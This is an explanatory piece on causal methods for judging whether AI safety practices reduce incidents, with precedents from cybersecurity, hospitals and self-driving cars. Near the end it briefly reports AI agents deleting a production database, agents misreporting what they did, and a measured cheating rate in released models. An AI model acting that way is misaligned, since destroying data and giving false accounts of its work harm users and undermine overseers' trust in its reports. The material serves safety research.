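The algorithm deletes a link when it fails to detect an association, so with few data it can delete links that are real. In the 200-model example, the practice and incidents are associated in the raw data (p = 0.04), so the algorithm keeps their link in the first round. With scale held fixed, a chi-square test gives p = 0.21, and the algorithm deletes the link. The resulting graph would imply that the practice has no effect, although in this invented data set the practice cuts the risk by more than a third. A real common cause could disappear from a learned graph in the same way, and the analyst would then not adjust for it.

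Some researchers check a graph they drew themselves by comparing it with one learned from data, as *BriDGE the gap* does for a behavioural experiment. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, tried a strict version of this check, which rejects any graph that is not equivalent to the learned one. On simulated data with 20 variables and 1,000 samples, it rejected almost every graph, including the true one, so disagreement with a learned graph is poor evidence against an expert's graph.

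Counting failed tests is not much better unless there is something to compare the count with. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023), Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues tested three graphs that specialists broadly accept or that follow from a system's design. The graphs failed 8% of their tests for proteins in human cells, 50% for cars and 22% for a cloud service, where 5% would be normal if the graphs and the tests were sound. They therefore shuffle the variable names on a graph many times and check whether the original fails fewer tests than the shuffled versions. All three accepted graphs did significantly better than chance, but on the protein data, the graphs from two of three discovery algorithms did not. They call a graph that does better "corroborated (but not verified)".

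They also check whether a graph is specific enough for this comparison with shuffled graphs to be informative. The four-variable graph of compute, use, practice and incidents is not specific enough. Its variable names can be arranged in 24 ways, and four of these keep the missing arrow between compute and incidents. One in six shuffled graphs is therefore equivalent to the original, well above the method's 5% limit.

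Doing better than chance is also a much lower standard than being right. Orchard and colleagues developed tests of whether a graph is true, based on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a chatbot's use jumps tenfold in a week and its incidents jump too. If the graph has no path from use to incidents, the second jump would be an unlikely coincidence. For every variable except the one where the disturbance began, the tests measure how improbable its value is given its direct causes in the graph, then combine the results. One extreme event can be enough to reject a graph. In a cloud service, these tests often rejected a graph based on the map of which services depend on one another, even though that graph did better than chance.

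The method needs plenty of ordinary data as a baseline, so it suits a developer with weekly logs better than an outsider with a list of releases. It also detects only some errors, mainly cases where the graph gives the wrong causes for a variable that the disturbance affected.

For a small set of public records, the more promising use of algorithms is to suggest corrections to a graph that people have drawn. In Ankan and Textor's *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery* (2025), tests indicate where an arrow seems to be missing or unnecessary, and an expert decides which way a new arrow should run. In simulations, this method began to do better than learning from data alone once the expert got two in three directions right. People who study AI companies should often be that accurate, because dates determine many of the directions. In *From Guess2Graph* (2026), Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues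 trust experts less and use their guesses only to choose the order of the tests. Researchers would still have to think of unmeasured variables, such as attention to safety, themselves, because the tests can point only to pairs of measured variables.

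## Have estimates of this kind worked for AI or in other fields?

No published study appears to estimate how a safety practice changes the rate of incidents involving AI models. Other fields have worked on the same problem for longer. Cybersecurity is the closest, because there too, firms adopt precautions after incidents and large firms attract more attackers.

The closest study for AI examines what companies did about incidents that had already happened. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, searched the reports on 480 incidents in the AI Incident Database for evidence that companies had met the monitoring and reporting provisions of three sets of rules, including the EU AI Act. Companies had detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. In 21 of those 24 (87.5%), the company counted as at least partly compliant with the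 act's duty to monitor systems after release, compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

The sample contains only incidents, so this comparison can't show that monitoring prevents them. The comparison is also partly circular, because compliance was coded from the method of detection as well as from keywords about monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses incidents that companies find and fix before anyone else notices.

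Less rigorous claims are easier to find. The consultancy EY surveyed companies and reports that those with measures such as real-time monitoring and oversight committees see far fewer AI risks. The survey covers businesses' own use of AI, so it is weak evidence about model developers, and EY sells advice on such measures. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025), a forecast based on the OECD monitor's data for 2018 to 2024, cites one company's intervention as an example of how such measures can curb misuse. The monitor's counts have no denominator, so a fall in them could also come from lower use or less press coverage.

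### A simulation that assumes the answer

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate a market of six AI providers over 40 monthly rounds. Each provider divides its budget between research, safety and product. Its chance of an incident in a given month starts at 20%, and the program multiplies this by

1 − 1.5 × (share of the budget spent on safety)

A provider that spends nothing on safety keeps the 20%, one that spends a fifth of its budget gets 14%, and one that spends two fifths gets 8%. The program then adjusts for market share, past incidents and sanctions.

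The simulation's formula assumes that safety spending prevents incidents, so any proper comparison of the simulated providers would find that effect. Such a finding can't be evidence that safety spending works in real companies. Dave and colleagues list the 20% base rate as an assumption and describe the whole simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. Their own question is what happens when the designers of AI benchmarks keep the test items secret.

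The simulation might still be useful for checking an analyst's method. In the simulation, a larger market share and past serious incidents both raise the chance of an incident. An analyst could generate records, apply backdoor adjustment and see whether the answer matches the formula. A match would show only that the method works when the analyst has the right graph.

### Why security can look harmful

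Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, explain harm to firms through factors that researchers can measure only indirectly, including a firm's security, its exposure and the threat it faces. They show that simple correlations can make firms that spend more on security, or install updates, appear to suffer more compromises. In studies that account for threat and exposure, security explains an important part of the differences in harm between firms, especially if the study uses several indicators of security.

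Exposure is close to what scale (S) means for AI models. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a later review of 18 studies, describes a study of web hosting companies in which exposure, measured by the number of internet addresses and domains that each company managed, explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A small error in measuring exposure could therefore hide the effect of a precaution. The 3% is not the share of abuse that security prevents, because a precaution that every company takes explains none of the variation, however well it works.

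### The Israeli firms

The most instructive precedent is *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues. It draws on a compulsory survey that Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics sent in 2020 and 2021 to 2,500 private firms with more than ten employees. The 2,020 firms that replied reported which of 20 security controls they used and whether they had needed to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months.

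Gandal and colleagues studied the 993 firms that knew of a set of government security directives from June 2017. Of these firms, 46% had handled an attack. The researchers focused on six basic controls: a strong password policy, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. Thirty-seven percent of the firms used all six.

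First they ran an ordinary regression that adjusted for revenue, number of employees, industry, and the use of cloud services, e-commerce and website data. Then they used an instrument. The table gives the change in the chance of an incident, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

| Security measure | Ordinary regression | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Using all six basic controls | +9.5 (3.4) | −37.9 (22.1) |
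| Each additional control, out of 20 | +2.3 (0.3) | −4.7 (2.8) |

In the 200-model example, adjusting for scale was enough to turn an apparent harm into a benefit. Here the security controls still looked harmful after the analysts adjusted for several measures of scale. Gandal and colleagues offer two explanations. Some firms probably installed the controls after an attack, and some were more attractive targets in ways that the regression didn't capture.

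### How an instrument works

An *instrument* (Z) is a variable that changes how many firms adopt a practice but has no other connection with the outcome. It has to meet three conditions:

- It affects the practice.
- It has no unmeasured common cause with the outcome.
- It affects the outcome only through the practice.

The graph is Z → A → Y, and the backdoor path A ← L → Y can stay open. The analyst compares firms with different values of Z instead of firms with and without the practice. In a linear model, the effect is

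(difference in incidents between the two values of Z) / (difference in use of the practice)

The instrument is whether a firm said it had fully implemented the government's directives, and 384 of the 993 firms said they had. After adjustment for other characteristics, these firms were 15.4 percentage points more likely to use all six controls. The published estimate implies that they were about 5.8 points less likely to have an incident. If the controls are the only reason for that difference, then 15.4 extra adopters in every 100 firms prevented 5.8 incidents, and the effect of the controls is −5.8 / 15.4, or about −38 points.

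Gandal and colleagues calculate that the six controls lower the risk from 80% to 42% for large firms with high revenue, e-commerce and cloud services. The 95% interval for this 38-point reduction is wide, running from a fall of 81 points to a rise of five. If the controls help some firms more than others, the estimate applies only to firms whose use of the controls depended on the directives, not to those that would have used them anyway.

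### Is the instrument valid?

The third condition is the doubtful one. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and argue that vigilance affects incidents only through security precautions. But vigilance is the same thing as attention to safety (L), and a vigilant firm may also train its staff better, react faster to warnings and choose its suppliers more carefully.

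Even a small effect of this kind would matter, because dividing by 0.154 multiplies any error by 6.5. If vigilance prevents three incidents per 100 firms by other routes, the controls can account for only 2.8 of the 5.8 points, and their estimated effect falls from 38 points to 18. If the other routes account for all 5.8 points, the estimated effect of the controls falls to zero.

The survey measures some of the other routes. The directives fill more than 140 pages and cover far more than six controls. Firms with all six basic controls used 18 of the 20 controls on average, and the rest used 13. Gandal and colleagues estimate that using 18 controls instead of 13 lowers the risk for the most exposed firms by 23 points, compared with 38 points for having all six basic controls. The 38-point estimate probably includes the effects of other controls.

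Among firms with all six controls, 47% of those that had implemented the directives had an incident, compared with 65% of those that hadn't. Gandal and colleagues attribute this gap to timing, since firms that ignored the directives may have installed their controls only after an attack. The same gap would appear if firms that implemented the directives were more vigilant and prevented incidents in other ways.

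Gandal and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may have implemented the directives because of an attack. They argue that this would make the controls look less effective than they are, so their estimate is conservative. But other ways that vigilance affects incidents would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Restricting the sample to firms that knew of the directives could also bias it if both vigilance and past attacks led firms to learn about them, because awareness would then be a collider.

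The outcome is also an imperfect measure of harm. A firm counts as having had an incident if its staff had to handle an attack, even an unsuccessful one, and only about a tenth of these firms reported any harm. Better malware detection could raise the number of firms with incidents by revealing attacks that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Filters that automatically block clumsy attacks could lower it without preventing any damage.

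The change of sign is a good reason to distrust the ordinary regression, and basic security probably does at least some good. The 38-point figure is much less believable. The main lesson for a study of AI developers is that even the direction of the estimated effect may be wrong after adjusting for size and industry.

### Hospitals and insurers

Studies of data breaches at US hospitals had the same difficulty. Angst and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, found that hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach, according to a summary by Gandal and colleagues. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, separated hospitals' investments before a breach from those after one. They used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the risk of an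 event at each point in time, and found that hospitals that invested before a breach were less likely to have a later one.

Accurate dates therefore seem to matter a great deal, as they would for red teams that developers hire after an incident. They don't solve every problem, because hospitals that invest before anything has gone wrong may already be more careful than others.

Most later studies have better data but weaker designs. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* covers 11 industry studies and seven academic ones, few of which were designed to identify causes. Several use insurance claims, which are clearly better than attack counts because a claim normally involves a real loss and an insurer also knows which customers made no claim. One insurer reported that 0.19% of firms running their own Microsoft email server made a claim, against 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud email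 and 0.07% of those using Google's. No AI incident database could produce such rates. These rates are unadjusted, however, and the firms that choose each service may differ in other ways.

In a study of Microsoft accounts, two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organizations, two-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer claims. Companies that have the control may still leave some accounts without it. The review concludes that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. How a developer carries out red-teaming probably also matters more than whether it does any.

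Another result in the review looks like confounding. After a ransomware attack, 69% of organizations that used a second login step paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those that didn't. A second login step doesn't obviously help a firm restore its files, so the firms that use one are probably better prepared in general.

Another problem is that Microsoft and Google evaluated their own login systems, and a vendor is unlikely to publish a study that finds its product useless. AI developers would also be tempted to withhold unfavorable results if only they had the data.

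### Do more reports mean more harm?

Patient safety researchers have asked whether a hospital with many error reports is less safe or just reports errors more openly. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared medication errors in eight hospital units. Units with better leadership and working relationships had more detected errors, apparently because their staff were more willing to talk about mistakes. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell and colleagues, 2015) examined almost six million reports from English hospitals and found no association between a hospital's reporting rate and its mortality.

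Reports can also miss nearly all harmful events. Classen and colleagues (2011) compared ways of detecting harm from medical care in 795 patient records from three US hospitals. The methods together found 393 harmful events, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four of them, a recording probability of about 1%.

Hospitals can check their reports against patient records, and the nearest equivalent for a chatbot is its conversation logs. Outsiders normally can't read these logs, for good privacy reasons. Also, many harms happen after the conversation ends, so the logs would miss things that a patient's record would contain.

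### Crash reports and mileage

Self-driving cars are the AI systems with the best public records of harm. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Under a 2026 NHTSA notice, companies must report some crashes within five days and others within a month. These reports name the company, whereas the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the developer was unknown for almost half of the incidents in its tracker.

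But compulsory reports alone don't allow a fair comparison. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that authorities collect such data to monitor operations, and that analysts misuse them to rank companies without accounting for how far, or in what conditions, each one drives. Espeland (2026), an analyst at NHTSA, presented statistics on 1,493 crashes with slides stating that "no safety claims are being made".

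Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did the work needed for a comparison with human drivers. They took the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and reduced them step by step:

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Records that companies filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
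| Crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Of these, crashes in driverless operation | 64 |

The fourth step is necessary because people report only about half of their crashes to the police, while companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The three researchers read every description and judged whether an ordinary driver would have called the police.

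Calculating crash rates also requires mileage, which companies don't have to report. Only Waymo publishes enough of it, so only crash counts are available for the other companies. The study originated at IIHS, the insurance industry's road safety institute, whose *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless total at about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

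Without the judgement about police reports, Waymo would have looked about 70% more dangerous than human drivers instead of 68% safer. Only 17–19% of the reports on its driverless cars passed that step, so there must have been around 350 reports, or seven per million miles, and all of them would have been compared with police-reported human crashes. The judgement is subjective, but only a large error in it would change the conclusion. The researchers counted 64 Waymo crashes, and about 203 would have to count for Waymo to match the human rate.

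In September 2026, Waymo reported results for 270 million driverless miles through June, more than five times the distance in the independent study. By its own calculations, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The independent study found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%. The larger total is especially useful for severe crashes, since Lin and colleagues note that showing a difference in rare outcomes can take hundreds of millions of miles.

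Results also vary by city. In the independent study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. An analyst who compared companies driving in different cities could easily mistake an effect of the city for an effect of the technology.

Even this system has gaps similar to those in chatbot records. NHTSA is still correcting reports in which companies confused automated driving with driver assistance. A June 2025 rule change raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, so the number of reports could fall without any change in safety. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* complains that companies may withhold the description of a crash and the version of the software. Teoh and colleagues relied on the descriptions for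 their judgements, and researchers would need the software version to link a crash to a particular release.

### What carries over to AI models

The most useful thing to copy from vehicle statistics is a denominator like miles driven. AI developers could supply one by publishing the number of conversations for each model, though it would be cruder than mileage because most conversations offer little opportunity for harm. For systems that people download, nobody has even a crude count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven for autonomous vehicles, but it has to estimate the use of deepfake tools from GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that programmers give to software projects. Stars are an imprecise measure of use because many people star projects they never use, and someone can use a tool for harassment without starring it.

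A common threshold for incidents would also help. The police-report standard works because a crash happens at a known moment and usually leaves visible damage. Harm from an AI model's bad advice, or from emotional dependence on the model, is much harder to judge from a short description, and there are no police records of bad advice from humans for comparison.

The successful vehicle estimates also compare a whole product with human drivers, so they don't isolate the effect of any of Waymo's safety practices. For example, Waymo puts its system through a formal safety review before deployment. If every deployed version has passed that review, there are no unreviewed versions to compare them with (no overlap), and even excellent crash data can't show how many crashes the review prevents.

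Cybersecurity research comes closer to the right question, but it has far more firms to study. Gandal and colleagues studied 993 firms, and their estimate for the basic controls still had a standard error of 22 percentage points. With an equally good instrument and 200 independent AI models, the standard error would be about 49 points. If the 200 models carried only as much information as 36 independent ones, as in the earlier example with 20 developers, the standard error would be about 116 points, which is more than the difference between certain harm and none. The instrument would also become too weak to trust. By a common rule of thumb, the F-statistic for the instrument's effect on the practice should be above ten. It was 25.7 in the study by Gandal and colleagues, and would fall to about five with 200 independent models and about one with 36.

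## Which study designs could do better than adjustment?

Backdoor adjustment fails if attention to safety (L) affects both the safety practice and the incidents, because nobody has measured L. An instrument like the one in the study of Israeli firms wouldn't require measuring L, but it would be far too weak with a few dozen developers. Several other designs don't require it either. Each replaces the assumption of no unmeasured common cause with a different one, which may be easier to defend.

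### Before-and-after comparisons with a control group

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in incidents among developers that adopt a practice with the change over the same period among developers that don't. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) calls the method the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences.

Suppose some chatbots get a new self-harm safeguard in July and others don't. Incidents per billion conversations fall from 40 to 30 in the first group and rise from 20 to 24 in the second. The estimated effect is (30 − 40) − (24 − 20) = −14 incidents per billion conversations. The groups may differ in attention to safety, as long as the difference stays the same. If careful developers always have 15 fewer incidents per billion conversations, the 15 cancels when the analyst subtracts each group's earlier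 rate from its later rate.

The key assumption of difference-in-differences is *parallel trends*, meaning that without the safeguard, the average change would have been the same in both groups. For AI, it matters a lot whether "the same change" means the same number of incidents or the same percentage. Suppose incidents rose from 40 to 46 in the group with the safeguard and from 20 to 24 in the group without it. The safeguard would look harmful in counts, because incidents rose by 6 with it and 4 without it, but slightly protective in percentages, because they rose by 15% with it and 20% without it. Percentages are probably the better choice, because growth in use multiplies incidents, and the probability that an incident is recorded cancels out of a ratio if it stays constant.

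Nobody can observe what would have happened without the safeguard, so analysts usually check whether the groups with and without it followed similar trends beforehand. This check can be falsely reassuring. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examined how an online consultation system affected antibiotic prescribing. Late adopters showed no significant deviation in the year before they adopted the system (p = 0.25). But when the researchers assumed that the small deviation in that year would continue in a straight line, no significant effect remained in any later period. With only a handful of AI developers to compare, even a large difference in trends could go undetected.

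The assumption is least believable when developers adopt a safeguard because of an incident. Suppose a chatbot averages 20 incidents a year, has 35 in an unlucky year and gets a new safeguard in response. If its count returns to 20 the next year while other chatbots' counts stay level, the method will estimate that the safeguard prevented 15 incidents, even if it did nothing.

A new law avoids this problem because no developer picks the date. An analyst could compare developers just above the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 with developers just below it, before and after January 2026. But the largest US developers already had safety frameworks, so the law may have changed little. Companies also prepare for laws in advance, and Baker and colleagues note that if an announcement already affects the outcome, treatment begins with the announcement. Finally, SB 53 introduced a duty to report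 incidents, so the state has no comparable reports from before the law took effect.

When developers adopt a safeguard at different times, early adopters make poor controls for late ones. Suppose a safeguard prevents two incidents per billion conversations in its first six months and eight in the next six, as each developer improves it. One developer adopts it in January and another in July. From the first half of the year to the second, the safeguard lowers the early adopter's incident rate by a further six per billion and the late adopter's by two. An analyst who uses the early adopter as the control will wrongly conclude that the safeguard added four incidents per billion conversations.

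Baker and colleagues warn that when units adopt a treatment at different times, the regressions researchers relied on for many years can get the sign of the effect wrong. They recommend comparing units whose treatment changes with units whose treatment doesn't, in a series of simple comparisons, and averaging the results. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used one of the newer estimators on open-source software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different times, and found faster work in the short term and more complex code in the long term. That study could draw on the public histories of many projects, but a study of AI developers would have few adopters and even fewer suitable controls.

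Even a perfect estimate would cover only the developers that adopted the safeguard, not those that a law would have to compel.

### Harms that the practice cannot affect

Uneven recording requires a different remedy, a *comparison harm*. This is a harm that the practice can't affect but that gets into the records in the same way as the harm under study. Epidemiologists call it a negative control outcome.

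In an earlier version of the 200-model example, the invented records included 80% of incidents in models with the practice and 40% of incidents in models without it. This turned a true risk ratio of 0.64 into a recorded ratio of 18% / 14% = 1.29. If the practice has no effect on the comparison harm, the true ratio for that harm is 1, and its recorded ratio is 80% / 40% = 2.0. Dividing the first recorded ratio by the second recovers the true ratio of 1.29 / 2.0 = 0.64.

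The calculation works only if recording is equally uneven for both harms. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, describe a study that did not meet this condition. It examined high potassium in patients who stayed on a drug that can cause it, and used bone fractures as the comparison. High potassium usually has no symptoms, so doctors find it only if they order a blood test. A fracture sends the patient to hospital whether or not anyone is monitoring them, so equal fracture rates would not show whether one group had more blood tests.

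Suppose a red team tests a chatbot only for dangerous medical advice. Bad tax advice might be a good comparison harm, because users would complain about it through the same form and the same journalists might cover it. Lawsuits over training data would be a bad comparison because, although red-teaming can't affect them either, they become public through the courts.

Moderate differences in how the two harms are recorded can change the corrected estimate. If users are quicker to report bad tax advice than bad medical advice, so that developers' monitoring has less effect on how much of it is recorded, the comparison ratio might be 1.5 instead of 2.0. The corrected estimate would then be 1.29 / 1.5 = 0.86, and most of the estimated benefit would disappear. The practice may also affect the comparison harm. If fixes for medical advice made the chatbot more cautious in general and prevented a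 fifth of the bad tax advice, the comparison ratio would be 1.6 and the corrected estimate 0.80.

Núñez and Matthews also suggest measuring the same harm at a time when the treatment can't have worked yet. Researchers have compared covid-19 rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated people during the first two weeks after vaccination, before antibodies form. For AI, the equivalent might be the weeks between the start of a safety programme, when a developer begins to monitor more closely, and the release of the first fix.

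Analysts can use comparison harms either to detect a bias or to correct for it. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) explains that correction needs further assumptions, which differ between methods. Even detection can fail, because opposing biases may cancel, as the same paper points out. If careful developers' models gave bad tax advice half as often, but each case was twice as likely to be recorded, the records would show no association between the developers' safety practices and this comparison harm.

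A drug-safety study shows how fragile the correction can be with real reports. *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors* (İnkaya and Güngör, 2026) compared four prostate cancer drugs using the US drug regulator's database of side-effect reports. The odds that a report mentioned cognitive problems were 2.49 times as high for enzalutamide as for the other three drugs. But the odds were also 1.34 times as high for 18 kinds of event that enzalutamide shouldn't cause. Correcting for this lowered the ratio for cognitive problems to 1.85, with an interval from 0.82 to 4.21.

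The choice of control events was critical. İnkaya and Güngör had to rebuild their first set because it included five known side effects of the drugs. Even with the better set, the conclusion depended on how they estimated the spread of the control events. When they compared each drug with the whole database, they tested 32 combinations of drug and harm. One defensible method left no significant results, and another left six.

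Dividing one ratio by the other also makes the estimate noisier. If the ratios of 1.29 and 2.0 came from 18 and 14 incidents of the first harm and 40 and 20 of the second, the corrected estimate of 0.64 would have a 95% interval from about 0.27 to 1.55.

### The front-door method

The *front-door method* allows an unmeasured common cause of the practice and the incidents, provided the analyst can measure what happens in between. Take the graph A → M → Y with the backdoor path A ← L → Y, where M is the rate of harmful replies that a model gives. *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (2023) gives the conditions in plain terms:

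- The practice affects incidents only through M.
- M shares no unmeasured common cause with the practice or with the incidents.

If both hold, Pearl's front-door formula gives the effect:

P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σₘ P(M = m | A = a) Σₐ′ P(Y | A = a′, M = m) P(A = a′)

The formula combines two estimates. The first factor is the effect of the practice on harmful replies, which needs no adjustment because nothing confounds it. The inner sum is the effect of harmful replies on incidents. The path M ← A ← L → Y confounds this effect, and adjusting for the practice blocks that path.

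In another invented data set, half of all models have the practice:

| Practice | Rate of harmful replies | Share of models with or without the practice | Risk of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | 20% | 34% |
| Yes | Low | 80% | 14% |
| No | High | 60% | 46% |
| No | Low | 40% | 26% |

The raw risks are 0.2 × 34% + 0.8 × 14% = 18% with the practice and 0.6 × 46% + 0.4 × 26% = 38% without it, a difference of 20 percentage points. Much of this difference arises because careful developers adopt the practice more often and their models are safer for other reasons.

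The front-door method first averages the risk at each rate of harmful replies over models with and without the practice. This gives 0.5 × 34% + 0.5 × 46% = 40% for a high rate and 20% for a low one. It then applies the two mixtures of high and low rates:

- With the practice everywhere: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24%.
- With the practice nowhere: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32%.

The practice therefore lowers the risk by eight points, not 20. This is the true effect in the example, and the analyst did not need to know which developers were careful to find it.

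For real developers, both conditions are doubtful. Careful developers probably also train their models on better data, so attention to safety affects harmful replies directly. Suppose the practice is useless, but 20% of careful developers' models have a high rate of harmful replies, compared with 60% of careless developers' models. With everything else in the example unchanged, the front-door formula would still give a reduction of about six points.

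The standard textbook example, which estimates the effect of smoking on lung cancer through tar in the lungs, has the same weakness. Whatever confounds smoking and cancer may also affect tar, as *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) notes. The front-door method has had few real applications.

The other condition fails if red-teaming prevents harm in ways that don't change a model's replies, such as leading the developer to ban abusive accounts. It also fails if published findings help attackers. When this condition fails, the formula estimates only the part of the effect that passes through harmful replies, under a further assumption. That estimate could still be useful. Scale would be less of a problem, because a version of the method allows for common causes of all three variables if they are measured.

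Developers can already measure something close to M. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how many replies another model grades as misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI grades real traffic the same way. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast, for a form of cheating, was 1.7 cases per 100,000, while the real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times higher.

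This tool could also fix part of the front-door argument. A developer could test the first step, from safeguard to harmful replies, by experiment, generating replies to the same conversations with and without the safeguard. Attention to safety couldn't confound that comparison. The second step, from harmful replies to harm, would still depend on observational records.

That second step may be weaker than it looks. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flags overconfident, flattering or otherwise worrying replies. After two weeks, nearly all said they were more aware of the risks, but this awareness didn't necessarily lead to discernible changes in behaviour. Using awareness as a proxy for safety would therefore have made the tool look successful.

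### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis keeps the adjusted estimate and measures how strong hidden confounding would have to be to explain it away. The risk ratio of 0.64 in the 200-model example has an E-value of about 2.5, as calculated earlier. A hidden cause linked equally strongly to the practice and to incidents would therefore need a risk ratio of at least about 2.5 for each link to explain the whole result. If one link is weaker, the other has to be stronger. For example, if having a careless developer only doubled a model's risk of an incident, careless developers would have to be 3.5 times as common among models without the practice as among those with it.

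A hidden cause of strength 2.5 could fully explain the risk ratio of 0.64, but it might explain only part of the reduction. For example, if careless developers made 50% of the models without the practice and 20% of those with it, and their models had 2.5 times the risk of other models, a practice with no effect would have a risk ratio of 0.74.

An E-value has to be interpreted by comparison, because there is no threshold above which a result is safe. It is also not the probability that the estimate is right. In the invented data, large deployments are four times as common among models with the practice as among those without it, and they have six to eight times the risk of small ones. An E-value of 2.5 is therefore not reassuring, because a hidden cause much weaker than scale could account for the whole benefit.

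*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends making such comparisons, naming the likely hidden causes, and giving a second E-value for the confidence interval. Here the confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.41 to 1.01. Because it includes 1, the second E-value is 1, which means the result is compatible with no effect even without a hidden cause.

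Analysts can also get the E-value wrong by putting an odds ratio, which many regressions report, straight into the formula. The odds ratio for the adjusted risks is 0.54, which would give an E-value of 3.1. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* advises taking the square root of the odds ratio first if at least 15% of cases have the outcome, which lowers the E-value to about 2.1.

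### Randomised rollouts

A developer could avoid confounding by switching on a safeguard for a randomly chosen half of its accounts. Both halves would use the same model from the same company, so the company's attention to safety would be the same for both.

Withholding a safeguard from people who may need it is hard to justify if the developer is confident that it works. But developers often introduce features gradually, and they could choose the order by lottery. A chatbot company could randomly assign each country to get the safeguard in March, April or May, and every user would have it by June. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, prove that if adoption dates are random, standard difference-in-differences gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average effect.

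The main difficulty is that serious harm is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a safeguard halves incidents, an experiment needs roughly 50 incidents in the group without the safeguard. At the invented rate used earlier, 20 incidents per billion conversations, each group would need about 2.5 billion conversations. Only the largest developers have that much traffic. A much smaller experiment could measure harmful replies, which are far more common than injuries.

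Randomisation also doesn't guarantee that harm is recorded equally in both groups. Núñez and Matthews point out that knowing which treatment they received can change what people in a trial report. Users who see a warning may become more aware of bad replies and complain more, so the warning could appear to cause harm. The developer should search both groups' conversations in the same way, with graders that don't know which group each conversation came from.

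Spillovers are harder to prevent. A criminal who encounters the safeguard on one account can open another, which may be in the group without the safeguard. Assigning whole countries to each group helps if people rarely cross between them, but it leaves fewer units to compare.

External red-teaming is harder to randomise than a filter, because it happens once per model and changes the model for everyone. A developer with more releases than its red team can handle could choose at random which ones get the full four weeks. Even then, learning much about harm would require many releases and probably cooperation between companies.

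Simulation can screen a safeguard before any user is at risk. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that engineers at the bank Nubank run batches of 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes, and have used them to catch failures in how an AI agent calls its tools. The bank still decides what to deploy based on what happens with real customers.

### Replaying incidents

An experimenter can also rebuild an incident that has already happened and change one thing. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, do this with a system called ROGUE-AI. It treats each report of a failure by an AI agent as a causal claim: a hazard (H) in the agent's surroundings made the harm (h) more likely. For a given model, the effect to estimate is

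P(h | do(H)) − P(h | do(no H))

In the replay of the Replit agent's deletion of a live database, an agent is asked to fix a bug in a small application. The application's tests use the production database, so running them wipes its records. The matched control is identical except that its tests use a temporary database. A program then checks whether the records are still there, since agents often misreport what they did.

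The system built 108 replays of 96 incidents, using 253 reports. The reports were checked first, and 76 needed corrections. One news story had blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

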